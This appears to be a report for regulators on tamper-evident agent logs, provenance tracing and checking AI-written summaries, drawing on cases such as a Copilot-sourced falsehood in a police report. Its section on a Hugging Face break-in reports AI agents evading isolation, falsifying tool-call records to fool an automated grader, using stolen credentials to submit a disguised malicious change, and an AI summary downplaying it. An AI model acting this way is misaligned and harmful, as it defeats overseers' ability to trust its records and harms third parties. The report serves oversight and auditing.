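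The entry has separate fields for the proposed action and the action carried out so that an investigator can compare them. A difference may be a sign of a fault or tampering. The entry also gives two model names because a provider may change the model behind a name, which is why *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both.

The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds hashes of the documents the agent retrieved and the tools it used. If someone changed the date in report 137 after the agent read it, the hash would show which version the agent had. A typed name is weak evidence that a person approved anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a person's approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, along with the text the person saw when approving it.

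A log entry can mislead if the steps around it are missing. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a safety check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the last step cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

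The log should also mark when each phase of the work begins and ends. Otherwise an auditor who finds no approval cannot tell whether nobody approved the work or the approval was not recorded. When several agents share a task, each entry needs to identify the agent or person that handed over the work, or an auditor cannot trace the work back past the agent that acted last.

The model's reasoning is the most contested field. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it differs between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. These are good reasons to omit it from a log that several companies will share. But without it, investigators lose some of the best evidence for separating honest error from concealment, so an AI company's own safety team should keep the reasoning, even if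 the company shares it only under strict conditions.

### How far the proposed logs can be trusted

Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels of tamper resistance. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. The second prevents deletion and reordering but does not link entries cryptographically. The third links entries in a hash chain, and the highest adds digital signatures that an outsider can check. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys have any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

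Most tools that companies use to track their agents are designed for honest operators. OpenTelemetry, for example, is a common set of conventions for recording what software does, which helps engineers find faults. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that such tools leave the log under the control of the operator, who may be a party to the dispute.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft format for agent audit logs that links entries with hashes and makes signatures optional. The format includes no method for publishing the log's state outside the company. *Notarized Agents* cites two other IETF drafts from 2026, one on receipts for the SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) and one on signed records of decisions to grant one machine access to another. An IETF draft can change or lapse, so a regulator should not yet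 treat any of these as a settled standard.

Research prototypes differ mainly in which kinds of tampering they detect. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) detected every type of edit its researchers tried, including changes to the recorded time, model and tool, but did not detect entries deleted from the end of the log. It can also flag suspicious combinations, such as a single request that reads private data from two offices, but it does not stop the request.

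Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected the changes at every position except the final entry. Sealing the entries in batches with a Merkle tree detected the changes at all ten positions. Neither method detected a second, conflicting version of the log, but publishing the hash of each batch exposed the conflict every time.

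They published those hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They put the cost of recording 100,000 entries in batches of 100 at $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers accept that a shared log or a time-stamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties agree in advance on whom to trust. A regulator probably doesn't need a blockchain, because the companies it supervises already have to send it records.

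*Right to History* (2026) applies the design of public certificate logs to agents' actions at the operating-system level. *Mandato* (2026) combines chained logs with signed mandates that set out what an agent may do. It also aims to record every call, even when parts of the system restart. This is still a target for future tests, but it addresses whether the log is complete, a problem the other designs mostly leave open.

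If the log is lost, the agents' output may still hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that puts faint statistical patterns into the words each agent produces, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In ordinary tests, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identities, it attributed only 21 to 24 percent to the right agent. The method cannot show whether an agent broke a rule, so it is a last resort.

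### The cost of keeping records

Writing a log entry takes far less time than a model call, which usually takes seconds. Attestation can take much longer, as *EnclaveX* (2026) and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) found for systems that run models on secure hardware.

| System | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Recording one event | 0.048 milliseconds |
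| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 0.17 milliseconds |
| Aegis, described in *Auditable Agents* | Checking and recording a tool call before it runs | 8.3 milliseconds |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail* | Producing one attestation | About 100 milliseconds |
| *EnclaveX* | Attesting the processor and graphics chip together | 1.2 seconds |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |

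The tests used different machines and measured different things, so the table shows only the rough scale of each overhead. A system can reuse an attestation, so most requests would avoid the longest delays. Reuse would not remove the delay from running the guardrail and generating the model's reply inside secure hardware, which added another 25 to 38 percent to the response time in *Proof-of-Guardrail*.

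An operator who repeats the attestation has to choose how often. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) studied agents on large scientific computers and found that checking every second detected a change after half a second on average, while checking every ten seconds took five seconds. Both delays are half the interval between checks, as expected when a change is equally likely to happen at any point in that interval. With one check per second, the overhead grew from 1.1 percent for 10 agents to 4.0 percent for 500.

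The system needs little storage too. The complete version from Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte. The extra structure also makes the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for a particular safety check, a text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned just the correct one. They had planted the incident and written the queries themselves, so real investigations will probably go less smoothly.

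Privacy is a harder problem because a complete record of an agent's work includes everything the agent read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing different readers different views of the record. An auditor would see which rules applied and who overrode them, while a person affected by a decision would see only the action that concerned them, the stated reason, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

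Encryption can enforce such limits. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those three. The protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. Destroying the batch key would make the contents unreadable but leave the hashes in place. Whether this counts as deletion under European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

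Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. An operator might therefore comply with a log that its own staff can edit. A regulator that wants stronger protection should ask for the log's hashes at regular intervals.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

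In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

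The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning. With these records, the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, work out the order of events and identify which agents had assigned work to others.

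Having two records also let them estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts, which they could not have done with the transcripts alone. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set contained only a bit over 90 percent of it because most transcripts had small gaps.

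The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the limits on time and computing power. METR worked out approximate times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A time field in every entry would have made this work unnecessary.

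The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set, that agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript did not show what had really run. One transcript shows a command to print the word "REAL," followed by the output "SPOOFTEST." All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Whenever agents mentioned a motive for tampering in their reasoning, it was to mislead the test's automated grader, not a human reader. The investigators could establish this motive only because OpenAI had kept the reasoning.

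OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries METR found in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both accounts could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed the attempts METR found. METR guessed that a grading model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, which counts against the first explanation.

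A tamper-evident log would have settled some of these doubts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had to rely on the company's statement. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not exclude it. They could have checked if someone outside that system had kept regular hashes of the board. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, however, because they were already false when they were entered, and the log would have preserved them that way.

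Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI's agents had not written, helped OpenAI recognize its part in the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.

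OpenAI had also received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to a previous run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since announced more sensors and monitoring of its models' reasoning, but in June the alert worked, and the problem was the decision made after it.

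Trade secrets limited what the public could learn. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This arrangement gave the investigators far more access than a public log would have, but readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

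The volume of material was the other major constraint. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. This used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators would not have had time to do the work without it, but it made errors, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

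One AI-written summary covered an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The summary did not make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged it substantially misleading. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behavior sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

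## Tracing each statement in a summary to its records

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham a report on the supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play Aston Villa there on 6 November. According to the report, the club's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the force had taken the claim from an answer by Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool.

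The falsehood arose at the AI stage. No record of the match existed, so a search of older files for tampering would have found nothing. Asking which record the sentence rested on would have exposed the falsehood, because its only source was Copilot's answer.

### The match that never happened

The officials belonged to a safety advisory group, which advises the city council on large events. The force's chief constable, Guildford (2026), later described how the error spread in a letter to Parliament. An intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain, and the result went by email to the commander planning the operation. The commander noted it in the operational plan, the intelligence manager repeated it to senior officers on 17 September, and it ended up in the 23 October report for the advisory group.

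The false match did not by itself cause the ban on Maccabi's supporters. The advisory group had already advised on 16 October that none should attend, and the written report was for a meeting to reconsider the question. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not include the error, but thought the report's inaccuracies would still have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

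The force was slow to establish where the match came from. On 1 December, Guildford told a parliamentary committee that the source was "social media scraping." On 6 January, he told it that the source was a Google search and that the force did not use AI, a statement he corrected six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that he had not intentionally misled its members, since nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity." In August 2026, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

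Cooke's team gathered about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and compared individual statements in the police report with the evidence. The table gives four of the eight inaccuracies Cooke listed. All but the first concern disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
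| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The Home Affairs Committee also traced some of the Amsterdam claims to a Copilot query. Others are harder to trace because the officer who met the Dutch police by video on 1 October turned his handwritten notes into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. As a result, the inspectorate could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

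### Four steps

Tracing applies the inspectorate's method to every statement in a summary, ideally before anyone acts on it.

1. Split the summary into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Attach to each claim the exact passages it rests on.
3. Check whether those passages support the whole claim.
4. List the claims without support and the records that no claim uses.

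Software can do much of the second step without relying on a model's accuracy. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts claims from each source document and copies out the words that support each one. The model does not give the position of those words, because models miscount positions and invent passages. Ordinary software then searches the document for the quotation and discards the claim if it finds no close match. The final summary may use only the remaining claims, and each sentence cites the labels of the claims it uses. The system cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4.

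The method guarantees that each sentence leads to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence. Guan lists several ways this can go wrong. The model can misread the passage, or supply the wrong name or date when it rewrites a claim to be understood on its own. The search can also find the right words in the wrong place, which is a danger when dozens of inspection reports contain the phrase "no leaks found."

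Suppose the summary of the chemical plant's 200 reports reads: "The plant tested every relief valve by the deadline, the last on 28 June. Inspectors found no leaks, and the plant has retrained its maintenance staff." This summary contains four claims.

| Claim | Passage | Does the passage support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant tested every relief valve by the deadline | The list of valves, and a test report for each one | Yes |
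| The last test was on 28 June | Report 137: "Relief valve tested 28 June" | Yes |
| Inspectors found no leaks | Report 91: "No leaks in the six valves examined" | No, because the plant has more than six valves |
| The plant has retrained its maintenance staff | None | No |

The model made up the retraining and overstated the finding about leaks. The list of unused records can reveal omissions, for example if report 52 mentions a slow leak at one valve. But if the summary cites 40 of the 200 reports, the list has 160 entries, and few regulators will read them all. They could search the unused reports for words like "leak" and read a random sample of the rest.

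One passage cannot establish a claim containing "every," "last" or "no," because another record could contradict it. To check "no leaks," a person or a model has to look for a leak in all 200 reports.

The forged date passes this check because report 137 does contain "28 June." But by tracing the claim, the regulator learns which record it depends on and where to start looking for an alteration.

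### Recording the links

An agency that wants to keep these links needs a consistent way to write them down. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard for this, called PROV, in 2013. It has three basic terms. An *entity* is a thing whose origin matters, such as a report or one version of it. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as an inspection or a run of the summarizer. An *agent* is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, so the term is not limited to AI agents.

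PROV also names the relations between them. For the valve test, the provenance of the summary might read:

- The summary *was derived from* report 137.
- The summarization run *used* report 137 and *generated* the summary.
- The summarization run *was associated with* the model and with the regulator's office that ran it.
- Report 137 *was attributed to* the inspector.

PROV can treat two versions of a report as separate entities, so the report that the inspector filed on 8 July and the altered one would each have an entry, with the edit as the activity between them. But a forger is unlikely to record the edit. PROV is a vocabulary for describing what happened and cannot detect an unrecorded edit, so the underlying records need a tamper-evident log.

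Signed media credentials add some protection for individual files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching them to photographs, videos and documents. The credential lists the file's origin and edits, and a digital signature ties that list to the file's contents. If the inspector photographed the valve's test tag with a camera that supports the standard, the regulator could check which key signed the photograph and whether anyone had changed it since.

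The credential cannot show that the tag was genuine or that it belonged to the right valve. A missing credential is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary software often strips this data when it converts or uploads a file. Signing the finished summary would help the regulator confirm which office issued it, but the signature alone would not connect the sentence about leaks to report 91.

### How well automated checkers work

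A long summary may contain hundreds of claims, so agencies will want software for the third step. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which concerns scientific claims, describes a typical setup. A search program picks the five sentences most relevant to a claim. A language model reads them, with instructions to use no outside knowledge and to watch for numbers, units and words like "approximately." It then labels the claim "Support," "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence." "Not Enough Evidence" may mean that the summarizer invented the claim, or only that the search missed the right sentence.

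When records have fixed fields, software can check some details directly. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker that compares the record numbers, names, figures and type of claim that a model declares with the underlying data. It rejected 80.3 percent of claims by GPT-4o-mini and 47.9 percent by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta warns that these are not hallucination rates, since a claim can fail the formal check even when the prose is right. When Sonnet had one chance to repair its claims, its pass rate rose from 52.1 to 54.3 percent, but it produced 0.47 fewer verified claims per example. An agency that watched only the pass rate could therefore favor summaries that leave things out.

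Free text is harder. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, tested several checkers on 734 claims from AI-written summaries of 22 books. Some of the results were:

| Method | Share of unsupported claims caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping at the first failed check | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failed checks in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% |
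| Search for relevant passages, then judge | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% |

For every 100 unsupported claims, the first version of VeriTrail would catch about 87 and raise about 110 false alarms. The second would catch about 71 and raise 23 false alarms. A regulator with enough staff to investigate false alarms should prefer the first. The models in this test are old, and newer ones probably do better, but a regulator will still have to choose between missed errors and false alarms. The easiest check to set up, giving a model the entire source and asking for a verdict, was the worst at catching unsupported claims.

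*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 13 checkers on examples from 14 benchmarks and found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt significantly improved the general-purpose models. An agency could write such examples from its own past cases.

Measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as support. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had people sort 50 sentences from AI-written reports into categories such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations." Their automated checker matched the human choice 76 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects hard cases, since the annotators also disagreed with one another and needed a third person to settle their differences.

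### Citations that look right

A citation can lead to a genuine, relevant document that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in reports by 14 models that searched the web. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

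For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations supported the claim. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7 percent of its pages were relevant, but only 47.7 percent of its citations supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this last measure, at 76.8 percent. A regulator who clicked on a few links just to check that they led to relevant pages would have trusted either model far too much.

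When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of. A summarizer given 200 reports may have the same trouble, which is a reason to give it fewer at a time.

These figures may overstate the problem. A language model scored the citations after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments, and it counted a citation as a failure even when its support was only uncertain. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the writer may not have intended.

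Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. An agency should therefore measure its own summarizer on its own records. The same paper found that models fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited. Fabricated citations should be easier to catch in an agency's files, because a program can reject a citation to report 237 when there are only 200 reports.

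### Summaries of summaries

Suppose a model summarizes the plant's reports in ten batches of 20 and then summarizes the ten results. Report 52 describes "a slow leak at valve 9, repair pending." The batch summary mentions "a minor leak, since repaired," and the final page reads "the plant repaired all leaks." If that last sentence links only to the batch summary, it passes the check because the batch summary supports it. A reader can find the error only by tracing the sentence back to report 52.

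VeriTrail automates that descent. It starts with a claim in the final summary and looks for supporting sentences in the layer directly below. It then checks the claim against the material the model used to write those sentences, and continues until it reaches the source text or the claim fails too many checks in a row. In the example, the batch summary supports the claim about repairs but report 52 does not, so the error probably entered when the model wrote the batch summary, and the agency knows which step to fix. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim can draw on several intermediate summaries, none of which supports it alone, so checking them one at a time would raise false alarms.

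Hirsch and colleagues studied three systems in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and assemble a report with citations. They found that some steps are much more error-prone than others. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of the sentences tested. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62 percent. The mistakes included missing citations as well as invented content.

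They also traced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the agent that assembled them. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. They raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percent, without making the reports worse, by telling that agent not to use uncited information and giving it passages from the original sources instead of other agents' notes. The gain is modest, but it supports giving whoever writes the final report, whether a person or a model, access to the source text.

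Anthropic has used layered summaries to look for misuse of its model Claude. In 2024 the company released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and it needed to spot harm that no single request would reveal. For example, a request to click a button may be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers. In the method described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the activity they cover.

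The report cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can go straight to the original material. Staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the originals and judged 96 percent of them accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98 percent complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a report built on 300 such summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. The quality of the second layer was harder to measure because it contains broader inferences.

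Sumers and colleagues had reviewers read the cited interactions and also a random sample. The sample matters because the model selects the citations and could pick those that best fit its conclusion. But the reviewers read these interactions when they agreed that a report indicated a possible violation, so the check works well for catching false accusations but poorly for finding harm that the summaries missed. To find that harm, they would also have had to sample interactions behind reports that looked innocent.

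### Five documents, one origin

Once the links reach the source records, an overseer can count how many separate sources a claim has. Suppose five documents give 28 June as the date of the last valve test: report 137, the monthly maintenance log, the quarterly return to the regulator, the insurer's file and the annual safety review. If they were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be

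0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If the other four copied the date from report 137, the chance is still one in ten.

The overseer can tell the difference by following the "was derived from" links back from each document until none are left. The safety review and the insurer's file took the date from the quarterly return, which took it from the maintenance log, which took it from report 137, so the date in all five documents has one origin.

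Guan's system treats the number of documents that contain a claim as a sign of its importance. This makes sense for news stories, on which Guan tested it, but in a reporting chain where each office copies figures from the last, a summarizer that counts documents this way will overrate figures that many documents repeat from a single origin.

Copies can also expose a forgery. If the clerk had filled in the maintenance log before anyone altered report 137, the log would still show 8 July. Guan's system looks for contradictions between claims that share a name or a number and presents both claims instead of picking one, so the regulator would see two dates for the same test.

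Like the copied date, the false West Ham match was repeated in several places but came from one source. It appeared in an email, an operational plan, a briefing to senior officers and a report to the advisory group, all of which went back to one Copilot answer. An officer who heard it at the briefing and then found it in the plan could easily have taken the plan as confirmation. When nobody has recorded how documents are linked, shared oddities are a useful clue. For example, five documents that misspell the inspector's name in the same way probably have a common source.

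Counting how many separate origins the records had would not have exposed the secret bombing of Cambodia. The radar sites wrote new false reports for each raid, so tracing the Air Force's totals would have led to many records, none copied from another.

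## Making every correction visible

Few regulators will trace every date in a summary back to its record, so the summary should show where the model has flagged a record as likely wrong. The model may propose a correction, but the system must keep the original value, the new value, the reason for the change, and the person or system responsible for it.

For report 137, the change record might look like this.

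| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Report 137, date of valve test |
| Original value | 28 June |
| Proposed value | 8 July |
| Reason | 28 June was a Sunday, when the plant is closed. The same inspector dated reports 136 and 138 on 8 July |
| Proposed by | The summarizer, with its version and the number of the run |
| Time | 12 January, 10:04 |
| Decision | None yet. The case officer will telephone the inspector |

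The regulator would then read: "Report 137 gives 28 June as the date of the last valve test, two days before the deadline. 28 June was a Sunday, and neighboring reports suggest 8 July, which would make the test eight days late. Nobody has confirmed either date."

If the inspector confirms 8 July, the case officer adds a second entry under their own name and leaves the first in place. The reason given for the correction has to be one a reader can check, such as "28 June was a Sunday," rather than "corrected for consistency."

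### The rule in drug trials and manufacturing

Drug regulators have required most of this for decades. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. Under the same section, "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information."

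That clause has been in force since 1997, but Gabriel Buta, writing for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry. Many teams assume they comply if they log who changed what and when. But if a log entry records that a clerk edited the test date in report 137 on 2 August and does not keep the old date, it still obscures what the inspector had written.

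Inspectors of drug trials and factories also use the acronym ALCOA for good data, which should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A date silently corrected to 8 July would be legible and accurate, but it would fail the other three criteria. The regulator could not tell who had supplied it, the model would have written it months after the test, and it would not be the value in the record.

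The main international guideline for clinical trials now covers corrections in more detail. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together, adopted the revision, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025 (*Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, 2025). The Federal Register announced it in the United States that September (*E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, 2025). The Swiss Clinical Trial Organisation (SCTO, 2025) counts the revision's new section on data governance among the most important changes, because the previous version said little on the subject. According to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, systems must document the first entry and any later change or deletion, with the reason "where appropriate."

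A change made in an AI summary can escape both sets of rules. If a model reads "28 June" in report 137 and writes "8 July" in its summary, the record itself is unchanged, so its audit trail shows no change. The plant and the regulator could both keep perfect audit trails while the person in charge read only the model's corrected date. Closing this gap means treating the summary as another version of the data, with its own change record.

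### The ozone readings that NASA kept

In 1985, British scientists reported a steep decline in springtime ozone over Antarctica. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not announced the discovery first. The usual answer is that NASA's software had thrown the low readings away, which seems to show the danger of letting software judge its own data. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching page from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says that NASA scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

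The scientists who processed the data give a different account. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software kept all the data and flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (DU), the standard measure of ozone, as possibly wrong. The instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, some of them inevitably bad, and nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. McPeters traced the myth that the software discarded data to a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on the television program NOVA.

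The limit also reflected a weakness in the method. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software estimated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. It could not reliably process values far outside that range.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | The satellite records very low ozone over Antarctica. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, writes to NASA about readings of around 200 DU at Halley Bay |
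| June–July 1984 | NASA processes the October data and notices a sudden rise in flags |
| October 1984 | New data from the South Pole station confirm the satellite's readings |
| December 1984 | The NASA team submits a summary of its results to a conference |
| May 1985 | The British team publishes its discovery in *Nature* |
| August 1985 | The NASA team shows its first map of the ozone hole at the conference in Prague |

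Slow computers and the lack of digital links put the processing about nine months behind. Shanklin's letter went to a NASA center that did not manage the satellite instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there contacted the center that managed them.

The worst delay came when the team saw the flags and, sensibly, compared the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station in Antarctica whose data it had. The station reported about 300 DU, a normal level, but its operators had taken the measurements at the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later withdrew the figures. Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the archive that NASA used.

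If the software had replaced each flagged value with the most plausible alternative, it would have entered about 300 DU. The reason in the change record would have looked sound, because a trusted ground station had reported that value, but the correction would have been wrong. The team still had the original readings, so it was able to extend the standard profiles to lower totals and reprocess the data.

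Joe Farman, who led the British team, said in a British Library interview that NASA had flagged about 70 percent of that October's data and that nobody was looking. He thought the software should have reported how much data it was setting aside each month. A reader posted the interview under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017).

The NASA team submitted its conference summary in December 1984, five months before Farman's paper appeared, which is good evidence that somebody was looking at the readings. Farman also accepted that NASA knew before the paper came out and had not deleted the readings. Still, a monthly count of flags would have helped people outside the team, who had no way to see that the number was rising. Schmidt blames poor communication between separate groups of researchers more than overconfidence in software.

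### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, a tool for writing police reports, originally discarded its first drafts, whereas NASA kept its doubtful readings. The tool, made by the American company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a narrative, which the officer edits and signs. Hundreds of US police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so a case often depends mainly on the account in the police report.

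Fradella and White describe a test on a past case in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the recording, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that." If an officer corrects such an error and the system discards the draft, the department loses evidence that its tool makes these errors. If the officer misses the error and the draft is discarded, nobody can later establish whether the officer or the model wrote the false sentence.

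The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 and found that it saved neither the first draft nor later versions. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design," because the company did not want "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official compared the tool to a word processor and argued that officers need not save every draft they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a report an officer types in a word processor. That answer is convincing, because an officer accused of lying could blame the software, and the software's draft is the best evidence of whether the software was at fault.

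Even finding the reports was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure sentence in each such report and found more than 3,000 by searching for it.

California then passed Senate Bill 524, which the governor approved on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a report written with AI must include a disclosure that AI was used, the name of the program and the signature of the officer who checked the report. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it drew on.

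Early versions of the bill, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), went further, requiring agencies to keep every draft and the software to keep every change and identify whoever made it. Later amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025). That document lists public defenders and EFF among the supporters and two sheriffs' offices as opponents. It also includes an estimate that compliance might cost more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or roughly $250 each.

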